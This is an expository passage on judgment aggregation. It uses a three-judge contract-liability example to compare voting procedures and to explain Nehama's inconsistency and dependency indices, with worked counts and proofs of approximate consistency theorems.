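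Under the *conclusion-based procedure*, the judges vote only on liability. The court finds the defendant not liable by two votes to one. Dietrich and List connect this with a minimal liberal view, on which a group should decide only what to do and leave its members' reasons private. The procedure is independent and nobody can manipulate it, but it leaves the questions of contract and breach unanswered. If the court later had to answer them too, it could not keep both conditions. Majority voting is not an oligarchy, so the answer on at least one premise would have to depend on votes about something else.

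Under a *sequential procedure*, the court takes the issues in a fixed order and votes on each one unless its earlier answers have already settled it. If both premises come before liability, the result is 111. If the order is contract, liability, breach, the court accepts the contract, rejects liability and must then reject breach, although two judges believe that a breach occurred, so the result is 100. If the order is breach, liability, contract, the result is 010. Each of these results is one judge's opinion, and whoever sets the order chooses among them.

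If the court votes on contract, then liability, then breach, its first two answers always match the majority votes on those issues, because every judge who accepts liability also accepts the contract. Only the answer on breach depends on votes about other issues. If judge 2 moves from 100 to 000, the contract fails, so the question of breach is open again and passes by two votes to one. The court's answer on breach changes although no judge's does. Douven and Romeijn's *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox* (2007) objects to this dependence on the order of voting and cites List and Pettit's view that ranking the propositions by priority would not remove the arbitrariness.

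A *distance-based procedure* returns the complete and consistent set of answers with the smallest total distance from the members' opinions. A common measure is the *Hamming distance*, the number of issues on which two sets of answers differ.

| Possible result | Distance from judge 1 (111) | Distance from judge 2 (100) | Distance from judge 3 (010) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
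| 100 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 010 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 000 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The judges' own opinions tie at 4, and only 000 is ruled out. Larger courts can avoid the tie. Suppose three of seven judges hold 111, two hold 100 and two hold 010. The total is 8 for 111, 10 for each of 100 and 010, and 13 for 000, so the court returns 111 and finds the defendant liable. If the two judges who hold 010 switch to 100, the total for 111 stays at 8 but the total for 100 falls to 6. The court no longer finds the defendant liable, although the same three judges still support liability. Under this procedure, votes on any issue can affect the answer on any other.

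Everaere and colleagues point out that the first three procedures need information that the votes do not contain, namely which issues are premises or in what order to take them. Distance-based procedures treat all issues alike, which is an advantage when there is no such distinction between them. But these procedures can produce ties, as they do for our three judges, and a group that must give a single answer then needs some way to break the tie.

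### Weaker forms of independence

The premise-based procedure violates independence on the conclusion alone, which suggests requiring independence only for the premises. Dietrich proposed this in 2006. He assumed that the number of voters is odd and that the premises are logically independent of one another and settle every other issue. He proved that the premise-based procedure is then the only rule that meets this weaker requirement, is always consistent and complete, treats all voters alike, treats all premises and their negations alike, and is monotone on the premises. Under these conditions, the decision on a premise can depend only on the number of its supporters. The same threshold must apply to a premise and its negation, and exactly one of them must be accepted, so the threshold has to be half the votes.

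This solution creates a problem when there are more premises. Suppose liability also requires that the claimant sued in time, and that each judge rejects a different one of the three premises and accepts the other two. Every premise passes by two votes to one, so the court finds the defendant liable, although all three judges think the defendant is not liable. Mongin (2008), in *Factoring out the impossibility of logical aggregation*, proved that this kind of conflict is general enough to restore the impossibility result. For the agendas his theorem covers, requiring a minimal form of independence and respect for unanimity again leaves only dictatorships. A group that restricts independence to the premises may therefore also have to overrule its members when they all agree.

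Other weakenings of independence let the answer on an issue depend on votes about some of the other issues. Mintz-Woo (2010), in *Independence Weakening in Judgment Aggregation*, adapts several such conditions from the theory of preferences. Some allow non-dictatorial rules, including some premise-based ones. But if the group must also treat all propositions alike in a sufficiently strong sense, a rule that satisfies independence on one proposition must satisfy it on all of them, which can undo the gain. Mintz-Woo concludes that one should give up equal treatment, because propositions have different logical roles.

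Douven and Romeijn prove that the trouble remains even if a group abandons independence altogether, as long as the rule is *structural*, meaning that it ignores what the propositions are about, what they are called and in what order they come. The judges' profile shows why. Suppose the court votes on every proposition that can be built from the two premises. Judges 1 and 2 alone accept "valid", judges 1 and 3 alone accept "breached", and judges 2 and 3 alone accept "not liable". Apart from their content, nothing distinguishes these propositions, since each has the support of two judges and exchanging the judges turns any of them into any other. A structural rule must therefore accept all three, which is a contradiction, or none. The same reasoning applies to propositions with a single supporter. On this profile, a consistent structural rule can accept only what all the judges accept, however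 it combines their votes on different issues.

The three-way tie under the Hamming distance comes from the same symmetry. The theorem does not apply to the premise-based procedure, because it distinguishes premises from conclusions, or to sequential procedures, because they depend on an order. Douven and Romeijn's result also requires a rich agenda and a special profile, in which every two members disagree about something or the group splits into equal parties that do. For all n members to hold different opinions, the agenda must contain at least log₂ n logically independent propositions and everything that can be built from them. Douven and Romeijn reply that such disagreement can occur in a real parliament, but they concede that good voting rules may justifiably depend on what a proposition is about. In that case, a group is free to abandon independence, and the theorem shows what kind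 of information it needs.

All these weakenings specify where a rule may violate independence, but not how often. Suppose a court of eleven always adopts judge 1's opinion, except that it returns 000 when judge 1 holds 111 and the other ten judges hold 000. This near-dictatorship is consistent, but it violates independence on all three issues, whereas the premise-based procedure violates it only on liability. The premise-based procedure is therefore better if we compare where the two rules violate independence. But the near-dictatorship departs from an independent rule on only one profile, while the premise-based procedure overrules the majority on liability on more than a fifth of profiles. Dietrich noted in 2013 that almost all the rules in the literature are open to agenda manipulation, though "in different ways and to different degrees". Comparing the degrees requires a measure.

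## Measuring inconsistency and dependence

The near-dictatorship and the premise-based procedure both violate independence, but to very different degrees. Nehama measures violations of each condition by the probability that a rule breaks it on randomly drawn profiles. The measure assumes *impartial culture*, meaning that voters draw their opinions independently and uniformly from the consistent ones. In the contract case, each judge then holds 000, 010, 100 or 111 with probability one quarter each. All 4ⁿ profiles of n judges are equally likely, so the probability of an event is the share of profiles in which it occurs. A judge's answers on the two premises are like separate tosses of a fair coin, and each judge favours liability with probability one quarter.

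Nehama calls impartial culture "certainly unrealistic", as its critics do, but defends it as the natural choice for proving lower bounds. Suppose every rule of some kind gives inconsistent results on at least a share γ of profiles, which are all equally likely under impartial culture. If another distribution gives each profile at least λ times its probability under impartial culture, the same rules give inconsistent results under that distribution with probability at least λγ. No useful bound can hold for every distribution, because for any given rule, some distribution puts all its weight on profiles where that rule is consistent.

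### Two indices and two tests

The *inconsistency index* of a rule F is the probability that it returns an inconsistent result. Writing 𝕏 for the set of consistent opinions and X for a random profile of consistent voters,

IC(F) = Pr[F(X) ∉ 𝕏].

The *dependency index* compares two profiles that agree on one issue. Draw a profile X, keep every vote on issue j, and redraw the rest at random, so that each voter still holds a consistent opinion. Call the new profile Y. The dependence of issue j is the probability that the collective answer on it changes, and the index is the value for the worst issue:

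DIʲ(F) = E_X [ Pr_Y ( F(X)ʲ ≠ F(Y)ʲ | Yʲ = Xʲ ) ],

DI(F) = the largest of DI¹(F), …, DIᵐ(F).

The inner probability is for a fixed X, and E_X averages it over all profiles. A rule is consistent exactly when its inconsistency index is 0, and independent exactly when its dependency index is 0. (Falik and Friedgut relax independence in a different way, as Filmus notes.)

In the court of eleven, the near-dictatorship's answer can change only if X or Y is the one profile on which it differs from judge 1's opinion. This gives a dependency index of about one in 2.1 million. The premise-based procedure has an index of 0.215, about 450,000 times as large.

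Both definitions describe tests one could run on a rule without knowing how it works. One tests consistency by drawing a profile, applying the rule and checking whether the result is consistent. One tests the independence of liability by drawing a profile, applying the rule, redrawing the judges' opinions while keeping their liability votes fixed, and applying the rule again to see whether the verdict on liability changes. Suppose the first draw is 111, 100, 010. Judge 1 must keep 111, since no other consistent opinion includes liability, but the other two may each hold 000, 010 or 100. If the redraw changes only judge 2's opinion, from 100 to 000, the premise-based procedure reverses its verdict, as in the earlier example, and fails this run.

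A rule that satisfies a condition always passes the corresponding test, and any other rule fails each run with a probability equal to its index. Majority voting among three judges fails the consistency test on six of the 64 profiles, so it has a probability of about 95 per cent of failing at least once in thirty runs. The near-dictatorship would usually pass a million runs of the independence test without a single failure.

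Nehama connects these tests with *property testing*, a branch of computer science that studies whether a few random queries can show that a large object has some property or is far from having it. For an independent rule on the conjunction agenda, the consistency test checks the equation used earlier to find all the exact rules, f(x) ∧ g(y) = h(x ∧ y), on random columns x and y. The inconsistency index is the share of pairs (x, y) for which the equation fails. Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues (2019), in *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation*, study the case where f, g and h are the same function, so that the rule is systematic.

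### How far a rule is from obeying a condition

The *distance* between two rules F and G is the probability that they give different results on a random profile:

d(F, G) = Pr[F(X) ≠ G(X)].

A single differing answer makes the results different, however many issues there are.

Nehama proves that the inconsistency index IC(F) equals the distance from F to the nearest consistent rule. Replacing each inconsistent result of F with any consistent opinion gives a consistent rule that differs from F only where F is inconsistent. No consistent rule can be closer, because it must differ from F wherever F is inconsistent. For majority voting among three judges, the nearest consistent rules differ from it on exactly the six profiles that produce a contradiction. Any of the four consistent opinions can be used on each of these profiles, so there are 4⁶ = 4,096 such rules. They include the premise-based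 procedure and each sequential procedure described earlier.

A dependent rule F may return yes on an issue in some profiles and no in others, even when the votes on that issue are the same. An independent rule can be built from F by choosing one answer for each pattern of votes on each issue. The new rule always returns the answer that F gives more often for that pattern, or yes if there is a tie. Nehama shows that if the dependency index of F is at most δ and there are m issues, the new rule lies within 2mδ of F.

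To derive this bound, let q be the share, among profiles with a given pattern, on which F returns the less frequent answer. The repair changes F's answer on exactly that share. Two random profiles with the pattern receive different answers with probability 2q(1 − q), which is the pattern's contribution to the index. Because q is at most one half, 2q(1 − q) lies between q and 2q. Averaging over all patterns shows that the repair changes the answer on issue j on a share of profiles between DIʲ/2 and DIʲ. Summing over the issues gives a distance of at most mδ. Nehama's proof uses a cruder estimate at this step, which accounts for the extra factor of two.

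No independent rule can do better than this repair on a single issue, so a rule with a large dependency index is far from every independent rule. Nehama's lower bound on that distance is half the index. The repair can create new contradictions, but only on profiles where it changes the result. Nehama points out that the inconsistency indices of any two rules never differ by more than the distance between them.

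These links settle the easy direction of the main problem, which is that any rule within δ of an independent and consistent rule has an inconsistency index of at most δ and a dependency index of at most 2δ. It is much harder to establish whether a rule with small indices must be close to one that is both independent and consistent, because the nearest consistent rule and the nearest independent rule may be quite different.

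### Counting the 64 profiles

With three judges, majority voting has a dependency index of 0 because it is independent. Its inconsistency index is 6/64 because it gives contradictory results on six of the 64 profiles.

The premise-based procedure has an inconsistency index of 0, and all of its dependence is in the collective judgement on liability. The following count groups the profiles by their votes on liability.

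| Judges who vote "liable" | Possible vote patterns | Profiles with each pattern | Of these, profiles on which both premises pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 27 | 0 |

If two or three judges vote for liability, both premises have a majority, so the court always finds the defendant liable. If no judge votes for liability, each judge accepts at most one premise. The premises then receive at most three yes votes in total, but two majorities require four, so the court always finds the defendant not liable.

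Only the three patterns with a single vote for liability leave the verdict open. One judge holds 111 and the others may each hold 000, 010 or 100, which gives nine profiles. Both premises pass on two of the nine, when one of the other judges holds 100 and the other 010. These are the paradoxical profiles. Two random draws from the nine give different verdicts with probability 2 × 2/9 × 7/9 = 28/81. The three patterns together cover 27 of the 64 profiles, so the dependency index is

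27/64 × 28/81 = 7/48,

or about 0.146.

In each of the open patterns, "not liable" is the more frequent verdict, by seven profiles to two, so the repair produces issue-by-issue majority, at a distance of 6/64 from the original procedure. This is far below Nehama's general bound, 2 × 3 × 7/48 = 7/8. The bound allows for equal dependence on all three issues, whereas this procedure has dependence on only one.

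A court can also remove only half of the contradictions. Each open pattern contains two paradoxical profiles, and the court could deduce liability from the premises on one of them and keep the contradictory majority answers on the other. For example, it could deduce liability this way only when the judges holding 111, 100 and 010 sit in that order around a table. Three contradictions remain, so the inconsistency index is 3/64. Within each open pattern, one profile in nine now leads to liability, so the dependency index is 27/64 × 2 × 1/9 × 8/9 = 1/12.

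| Rule | Inconsistency index | Dependency index | Distance from majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-by-issue majority | 6/64 ≈ 0.094 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority with half the contradictions repaired | 3/64 ≈ 0.047 | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 | 3/64 |
| Premise-based procedure | 0 | 7/48 ≈ 0.146 | 6/64 |
| Dictatorship of one judge | 0 | 0 | 30/64 = 15/32 |

Across the first three rows, the court gives up independence to gain consistency, but not at a constant rate. Repairing the first three contradictions adds 4/48 to the dependency index, and repairing the other three adds only 3/48. The second repair in a pattern adds less to the index than the first, so a court that wanted to keep exactly three contradictions would do better to repair both profiles in one pattern and one in another. This would lower the dependency index from 1/12 to 11/144, or about 0.076.

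Both halfway rules treat some judges differently from others. The six paradoxical profiles contain the same three opinions and differ only in which judge holds which opinion, so an anonymous rule, which treats all judges alike, must return the same result on all six. If it uses majority voting on all other profiles, it must remove the contradictions from all six or from none.

The dictatorship scores zero on both indices, but it departs from majority voting on nearly half the profiles. An oligarchy of two judges also scores zero on both and is slightly closer to majority voting, at a distance of 28/64. Each of the first three rules in the table is 28/64 from its nearest exact rule, so moving along the curve exchanges one defect for the other without bringing the court closer to a rule that has neither.

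Recent work often measures distance one issue at a time. In *Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates*, Alekseev and Filmus (2025) compare two independent rules by the probability that they disagree on each issue, using the distribution of votes on that issue. They allow any distribution of opinions that gives every consistent opinion a positive probability. Under impartial culture, majority voting and judge 1 disagree about the contract on 1/4 of profiles, about the breach on 1/4, and about liability on 3/16. The distance between the complete results, 15/32, must lie between the largest of these figures and their sum. The choice between measuring distance by issue and by complete result therefore makes little difference to a theorem about closeness when the number of issues is fixed.

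### What happens in larger courts

Majority voting becomes less consistent as the court grows. List calculated the probability of a contradiction under impartial culture as 0.0938 for three judges, 0.2157 for eleven, 0.2487 for 31 and 0.2499 for 51, and observed that it appears to converge to 0.25.

The earlier count for eleven voters shows why. In any court with an odd number of judges, both premises pass on a quarter of all profiles, and removing those on which liability passes too leaves the contradictory ones:

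IC(majority) = 1/4 − Pr[more than half the judges favour liability].

For three judges, this is 16/64 − 10/64 = 6/64. Each judge favours liability with probability one quarter, so in a large court about a quarter of the judges do, and a majority for liability is very rare. Its probability for n judges is at most (3/4)^(n/2), which is below one in a million for 101 judges. Each premise, however, has expected support of exactly one half, so it is as likely to pass as to fail however large the court is.

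Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, note that List's convergence theorems did not settle the case of impartial culture, and prove a general theorem that covers it. The intuition is that vote totals in a large group fall close to their expected values, so the likelihood of a paradox depends on which results are possible near those values. Under impartial culture, both premises are tied in expectation, so small fluctuations decide whether each one passes.

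On the xor agenda, majority voting does even worse. With three judges, the result is inconsistent whenever they hold three different opinions, which happens on 24 of the 64 profiles. In large groups, the majority answers on the three issues become almost independent, so all eight combinations are about equally likely. Four are inconsistent, so the index tends to one half.

A larger court also has more ways to trade one condition for the other while treating its members alike. Suppose a court of eleven decides the premises by majority, and finds the defendant liable if a majority favours liability, or if both premises pass and at least k judges favour liability. If k is 6, this is majority voting. If k is 1, it is the premise-based procedure, because whenever both premises pass, at least one judge must accept both.

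| Support required before the court deduces liability (k) | Inconsistency index | Dependency index |
|---|---|---|
| 6 judges (majority voting) | 0.216 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.149 | 0.023 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.109 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.191 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.213 |
| 1 (premise-based procedure) | 0 | 0.215 |

The first step is to deduce the verdict when exactly five judges favour liability. Both premises pass on 83 per cent of these profiles, so the verdict depends only slightly on the other votes, and deducing it removes almost a third of the contradictions. The next step removes more contradictions but adds nearly four times as much dependence.

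The same figures show that majority voting is not the best independent rule for this court. A better rule decides each premise by six votes and, for each pattern of liability votes, returns the verdict that the premise-based procedure gives more often. The defendant is then liable whenever at least five judges say so. This rule is also fully independent, but its inconsistency index is 0.163, compared with 0.216 for majority voting. In a very large court that decides the premises by majority, the best threshold for liability is only slightly above a quarter of the votes, because average support for liability is a quarter and support well above that is a sign that both premises have passed. Part of the inconsistency of majority voting therefore comes from a badly chosen threshold, and a court can remove that part without giving up any independence.

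### What the indices leave out

The inconsistency index gives every contradiction the same weight. When ten candidates are ranked, a cycle among the three weakest counts as much as a cycle that includes all ten, although a group that only needs a winner could ignore the cycle among the weakest. The index also gives every profile the same weight. The court of eleven that follows judge 1 but acquits when all the judges vote "liable" has an index of one in 4,194,304. It would have the same index if its one contradiction occurred on a profile where the judges were deeply divided, although most people would think it worse to overrule unanimous judges.

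The dependency index has a similar gap, because it records only the highest dependence of any issue. Suppose the three judges use majority voting, but adopt the presiding judge's complete opinion whenever the majority answers are contradictory. This rule is consistent and differs from majority voting on the same six profiles as the premise-based procedure, but not always on the same issue. The court departs from the majority on liability if the presiding judge holds 111, on the breach if he or she holds 100, and on the contract if he or she holds 010. Each issue is affected on only two profiles. The dependence is 7/144 for liability and 3/64 for each premise, so the index is 7/144, a third of the figure for the premise-based procedure.

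This rule is better by Nehama's measure than the premise-based procedure and the halfway rules. Yet it is just as far from the nearest independent rule, at 6/64, and it gives one judge a special power. It spreads the same amount of dependence over three issues, which is also why the bound on distance has to grow with the number of issues.

Averaging over the issues would remove most of the difference. *Approximate Judgement Aggregation (for the case of the doctrinal paradox)* (Nehama, 2010) defines the independence test this way, with the issue drawn at random. The premise-based procedure then scores 0.049 and the presiding judge's rule 0.047. But the average can be low even when a rule decides one important issue in a highly dependent way, if it decides many others independently. For theorems with a fixed number of issues, m, the choice between the maximum and the average hardly matters,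 because the maximum is at least the average and at most m times as large.

Neither version reflects which votes an answer depends on. Under the premise-based procedure, the verdict on liability depends on the votes on its premises, and critics of independence think it should. Under the sequential procedure that votes on contract, then liability, then breach, the court may reject the breach because it has already rejected liability. The dependency index of that procedure is 9/64, slightly lower than the 7/48 of the premise-based procedure, but someone who believes that verdicts should follow from reasons would rank the premise-based procedure higher.

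Finally, the two indices are not on the same scale. A rule that always returns 110 has an inconsistency index of 1, but no rule can have a dependency index above one half, because two random draws from a pattern disagree at most half the time. The dependency index of 0.146 and inconsistency index of 0.094 in the three-judge table therefore don't show that the court loses more independence than it gains in consistency. Measured by distance, the loss and gain are equal, since majority voting lies 6/64 from the nearest consistent rule and the premise-based procedure lies 6/64 from the nearest independent one.

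## Rules that nearly satisfy both conditions

A rule might have a small inconsistency index and a small dependency index, yet be far from every rule for which both are zero. Ruling this out requires proving that for any distance ε > 0, say 0.1, there is a δ > 0 such that every rule whose two indices are at most δ lies within ε of a rule that is exactly consistent and independent.

Some such δ always exists trivially. On the contract agenda with n judges, each profile has probability 4⁻ⁿ, so a rule with an index below roughly that level satisfies the condition exactly, as Nehama pointed out in 2010. A theorem is therefore informative only if δ shrinks much more slowly than 4⁻ⁿ as n grows. Nehama looked for a δ that shrinks no faster than a fixed power of 1/n.

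Nehama found one for truth-functional agendas in which every conclusion is a conjunction or an xor of premises. With m issues and n voters, a rule lies within ε of an exactly consistent and independent rule if both its indices are below

(1/n²) · (ε/10m)^(m² + m − 1).

The theorem also allows negated premises and conclusions. "At least one premise holds" is the negation of "both premises fail", so the theorem covers the four-question court that can only have a dictator. It also covers every other conclusion that depends on just two premises, because negation turns any such conclusion into a conjunction or an xor. It does not cover conclusions such as "at least two of the three premises hold", or rankings, which are not truth-functional.

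The proof starts with independent rules on agendas with a single conclusion, which is either a conjunction or an xor. Nehama then adds more conclusions one at a time, and relaxes independence last. Negation needs no separate treatment, because it only renames the opinions.

### The xor agenda

The proof for the xor agenda is short if we write yes as 1 and no as −1. The consistent opinions 001, 010, 100 and 111 are then exactly those whose three answers multiply to 1, so a voter's third answer is the product of the first two. If x and y are the columns of votes on the first two issues, the third column is xy, multiplied voter by voter.

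An independent rule applies functions f, g and h to the three columns. The product f(x)g(y)h(xy) is 1 if the result is consistent and −1 if it is not. The inconsistency index, IC, is the fraction of profiles that give an inconsistent result, so the average of the product over all profiles is (1 − IC) − IC = 1 − 2·IC.

The same average can be calculated in another way. For any set S of voters, let χ_S be the function that multiplies the votes of the members of S. If S has an odd number of members, χ_S returns yes exactly when an odd number of them vote yes, as in the parity rules described earlier. These functions have three useful properties:

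- χ_S(xy) = χ_S(x)χ_S(y).
- The average of χ_S(x)χ_T(x) over all columns is 1 if S and T are the same set and 0 otherwise. Two different parity functions therefore agree on exactly half of all columns.
- Every voting function f is a weighted sum of parity functions, f = Σ f̂(S)χ_S, and only one set of weights works.

This sum is the *Fourier expansion* of f, and the weights f̂(S) are its coefficients. Each coefficient measures how close f is to the parity function χ_S, since f̂(S) = 1 − 2d(f, χ_S), where d is the share of columns on which the two functions differ. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1, because f(x)² is always 1.

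Expanding all three functions turns f(x)g(y)h(xy) into a sum of terms of the form

f̂(S)ĝ(T)ĥ(R) · χ_S(x)χ_R(x) · χ_T(y)χ_R(y).

The columns x and y are independent of each other, so a term averages to zero unless S, T and R are all the same set. What remains is

1 − 2·IC = Σ f̂(S)ĝ(S)ĥ(S), summed over all sets S.

Majority voting among three judges can be used to check the formula. Its expansion is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2. Three of the coefficients are 1/2 and one is −1/2, so their cubes add up to 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/8 − 1/8 = 1/4. Hence 1 − 2·IC = 1/4 and the index is 3/8, which matches the earlier count of 24 contradictory profiles out of 64.

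Suppose a rule's index IC is small, so that the sum is close to 1. The sum is at most the largest value of |f̂(S)| times Σ|ĝ(S)ĥ(S)|. The second factor is at most 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because the squared coefficients of g and of h each sum to 1. So some coefficient of f has absolute value at least 1 − 2·IC, which means f is within IC of a parity function or its negation. By symmetry, so are g and h.

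If the index IC is below 1/6, the sets whose parities approximate the three functions must be the same. Let A be the set for f, and replace f by the parity function χ_A or its negation, whichever is closer. The replacement changes the result on at most a share IC of profiles, so the index of the new rule is at most 2·IC. The new first function has only one nonzero coefficient, so the sum shrinks to a single term, ±ĝ(A)ĥ(A), which must be at least 1 − 4·IC. Therefore g is within 2·IC of χ_A or its negation. But g is also within IC of the parity of its own set, B, or its negation, so these two parity functions, negated where necessary, disagree on at most 3·IC of all columns. If A and B were different, they would disagree on half of the columns, which is impossible when IC is below 1/6. So A and B are the same set, and the same argument applies to h.

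Adding the three distances gives Nehama's theorem for this agenda. An independent rule with an index IC below 1/6 lies within 3·IC of an exactly consistent rule, which uses the same parity function on all three issues, possibly negated on two of them. The bound does not depend on the number of voters, so an independent rule that produces contradictions on 1 per cent of profiles is within 3 per cent of such a consistent rule, whether it is used by a court of three or a parliament. The bound is nearly as good as possible, since no consistent rule can be closer than IC.

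The formula also explains why majority voting does so badly on this agenda. With eleven judges, its largest coefficient is 0.246, so its index cannot be below 0.377, and the full sum gives an index of 0.426. As the number of judges grows, the largest coefficient tends to zero, so the index tends to one half.

Kalai had earlier used a Fourier expansion to study rankings. Nehama's argument works for an xor of any number of premises, and he extends the result to all affine agendas by rewriting each agenda so that all its conclusions are xors.

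### The conjunction agenda

The xor proof relies on functions that turn a combination of columns into a combination of answers and are uncorrelated. On the conjunction agenda, oligarchies meet the first requirement, because an oligarchy returns yes on x ∧ y exactly when it returns yes on both x and y. But different oligarchies are correlated. For example, the dictatorship of judge 1 and the oligarchy of judges 1 and 2 agree on three quarters of all columns. Filmus and colleagues note that none of the known proofs of the xor result carries over to conjunction.

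Nehama instead examines how much each voter matters. With 1 for yes and 0 for no again, and all columns equally likely, he uses two measures:

- The *influence* of voter i on a function g, written Iᵢ(g), is the probability that the result changes if voter i's vote is flipped. Political scientists know it as the Banzhaf power index.
- The *ignorability* of voter i under a function f, written Pᵢ(f), is the probability that f returns yes given that voter i votes no. Nehama introduced this measure himself.

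| Voter | Influence | Ignorability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any judge under three-judge majority | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Any judge under three-judge parity | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Member of a two-judge oligarchy | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge outside a two-judge oligarchy | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column are typical of oligarchies. A function that sometimes returns yes is an oligarchy exactly when the product is zero for every voter. We can leave out voters with no influence. Each of the others must have an ignorability of zero, so a single no from any of them forces a no. Since the function sometimes returns yes, it must do so when all of them vote yes, and only then.

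The key step in the proof is an inequality that links the two premises. For every voter i,

Pᵢ(f) · Iᵢ(g) ≤ 4·IC.

The court example shows why. Suppose judge 3 votes against the contract, and so must vote against liability whatever he or she thinks about the breach. Let the other two judges hold 111 and 100. Under majority voting, the contract passes anyway, but judge 3's vote decides the verdict on breach. If judge 3 switches between 010 and 000, that verdict changes, so the verdict on liability should change too. But the votes on liability are yes, no, no in both cases, so an independent rule must return the same verdict. One of the two profiles therefore produces a contradiction, and under majority voting it is the one with 010.

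Voter i votes no on the first premise in half of all profiles. In a share Pᵢ(f) · Iᵢ(g) of these, f still returns yes and voter i's vote decides the second premise. The profiles in this share form pairs that differ only in voter i's vote on the second premise, and at least one profile in each pair is contradictory. The index is therefore at least ½ · ½ · Pᵢ(f) · Iᵢ(g), which is the inequality above.

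So if a rule is nearly consistent, a voter whom the group can often ignore on one premise has little influence on the other. Nehama uses this to find a small set of voters who effectively make the decision. If f returns yes on less than a small share Δ of columns, the rule is close to one that always rejects the first premise and the conclusion, and such a rule is exactly consistent. The same applies to g and the second premise.

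Otherwise, call a voter *decisive* if his or her ignorability is at most Δ/n under f or under g. Such a voter nearly has a veto on at least one premise. If k voters have near-vetoes under f, they all vote yes with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and the cases where f returns yes despite a no from at least one of them add at most Δ/2. Since f returns yes on at least a share Δ of columns, k is at most 1 + log₂(1/Δ). With Δ = 0.1, that allows at most four decisive voters for each premise, or eight in all, however large the group is.

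The other voters have an ignorability above Δ/n under both functions, so by the inequality each has an influence of less than 4n·IC/Δ on either premise. There are at most n of them, so their combined influence on each premise is at most 4n²·IC/Δ. By a standard result, a function is nearly constant if the combined influence of all its voters is small. Therefore, once the votes of the decisive voters are fixed, f and g are nearly constant on average. Replacing f and g with the answer each gives more often for those votes changes each function on at most a share 4n²·IC/Δ of columns.

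The new functions depend on only a few voters, so the exact theorem can be used. If they depend on k voters in all, those voters can vote on the two premises in 4ᵏ equally likely ways. With the best choice of h, the share of contradictions is a whole multiple of 4⁻ᵏ. If the original index was small enough, this share is less than 4⁻ᵏ and must therefore be zero. The new functions then belong to an exactly consistent rule, and since neither always returns no, both must be the same oligarchy. The original h must also be close to this oligarchy, because h agrees with it whenever f and g do and the result is consistent.

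With two premises, the result is that every independent rule lies within

10 · (n² · IC)^(1/5)

of an exactly consistent and independent rule. The factor n² arises because the proof divides Δ among n voters and then adds up the influence of as many as n voters. The fifth root arises because 4⁻ᵏ can be as small as (Δ/2)⁴, and the combined influence contributes another factor of Δ. With m premises, the bound is 5m · (n² · IC)^(1/(m² + m − 1)), so it weakens quickly as premises are added.

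### Relaxing independence as well

Both proofs assume that the rule is exactly independent. If a rule F on m issues has a dependency index of δ, the repair described earlier turns it into an independent rule H within 2mδ of F, and H's inconsistency index is at most 2mδ higher than F's. The theorem for independent rules then gives an exact rule G close to H. The distance from F to G is at most the distance from F to H plus the distance from H to G.

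On the three-issue xor agenda, suppose that both indices of F are at most δ, and that δ is below 1/42. H is within 6δ of F and has an inconsistency index of at most 7δ. That is below 1/6, so H is within 21δ of an exact rule, and F is within 27δ of it. (The sharper estimate of the repair given earlier reduces 27 to 15.)

This step works for any agenda, so a theorem about independent rules yields one about rules that relax both conditions. Nehama concludes that researchers lose little by studying only independent rules. The result also applies to rules that are always consistent, meaning their inconsistency index is zero. If such a rule is far from every exact rule, its dependency index must be above some minimum. A group that insists on consistency and rejects oligarchies therefore has to give up at least a certain amount of independence, whichever procedure it uses.

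On the conjunction agenda, however, this guarantee covers only tiny violations. To show that F is within 0.1 of an exact rule, Nehama's method allows half of that distance for the repair and half for the second step. With two premises, this requires an inconsistency index of at most about 1.6 × 10⁻¹²/n² and a dependency index of at most about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³/n². The limit on dependence is this strict because the proof must allow for the worst case, in which every answer changed by the repair creates a contradiction.

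### How small the index has to be

Even for exactly independent rules, the bound for the conjunction agenda has little practical use. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.1 with two premises, 10 · (n² · IC)^(1/5) must be at most 0.1, so the index IC must be at most 10⁻¹⁰/n². For a court of eleven, that limit is about 8 × 10⁻¹³. A single profile has probability 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so a rule that produces a contradiction on even one profile exceeds the limit. Only independent rules that never produce a contradiction meet the requirement, and the exact theorem already covers them. The same is true of every court with up to 21 judges.

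In larger courts the theorem does go beyond the exact one, because 4⁻ⁿ falls much faster than 1/n². With 101 judges, a rule could meet the requirement and still produce contradictions on some 10⁴⁶ profiles, but a court using it to decide a thousand random cases a day would wait about 280 million years, on average, for its first contradiction. The theorem leaves open whether a quite different rule could produce a contradiction only once in a billion cases. With three premises, the required index falls to about 10⁻²⁴/n².

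The method of proof is part of the problem. Nehama's 2010 workshop version covers only two premises and has a factor of 5 instead of 10. This makes the permitted index 32 times larger, but for courts of up to 18 judges it is still below the weight of one profile.

Nehama's later journal article, *Approximately classic judgement aggregation* (2013), contains a much better bound. Filmus and colleagues report that, for systematic rules, it places the voting function within a constant multiple of (n · IC)^(1/3) of an oligarchy or a constant function. The required index is then of order ε³/n instead of ε⁵/n². The following table assumes, for illustration, that the constant is 1.

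| Index that guarantees a distance of 0.1 | 11 judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction, factor of 10 | 8 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Conjunction, factor of 5 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Conjunction, 2013 bound (systematic rules, constant of 1) | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Xor | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Probability of a single profile | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶¹ |

On that assumption, the 2013 bound would apply to rules for a court of eleven that fail on as many as 381 profiles. It would also restrict, though loosely, rules that are consistent on 99.99 per cent of profiles. In a court of 101, the voting function of such a rule would have to be within about 0.22 of an oligarchy or a constant.

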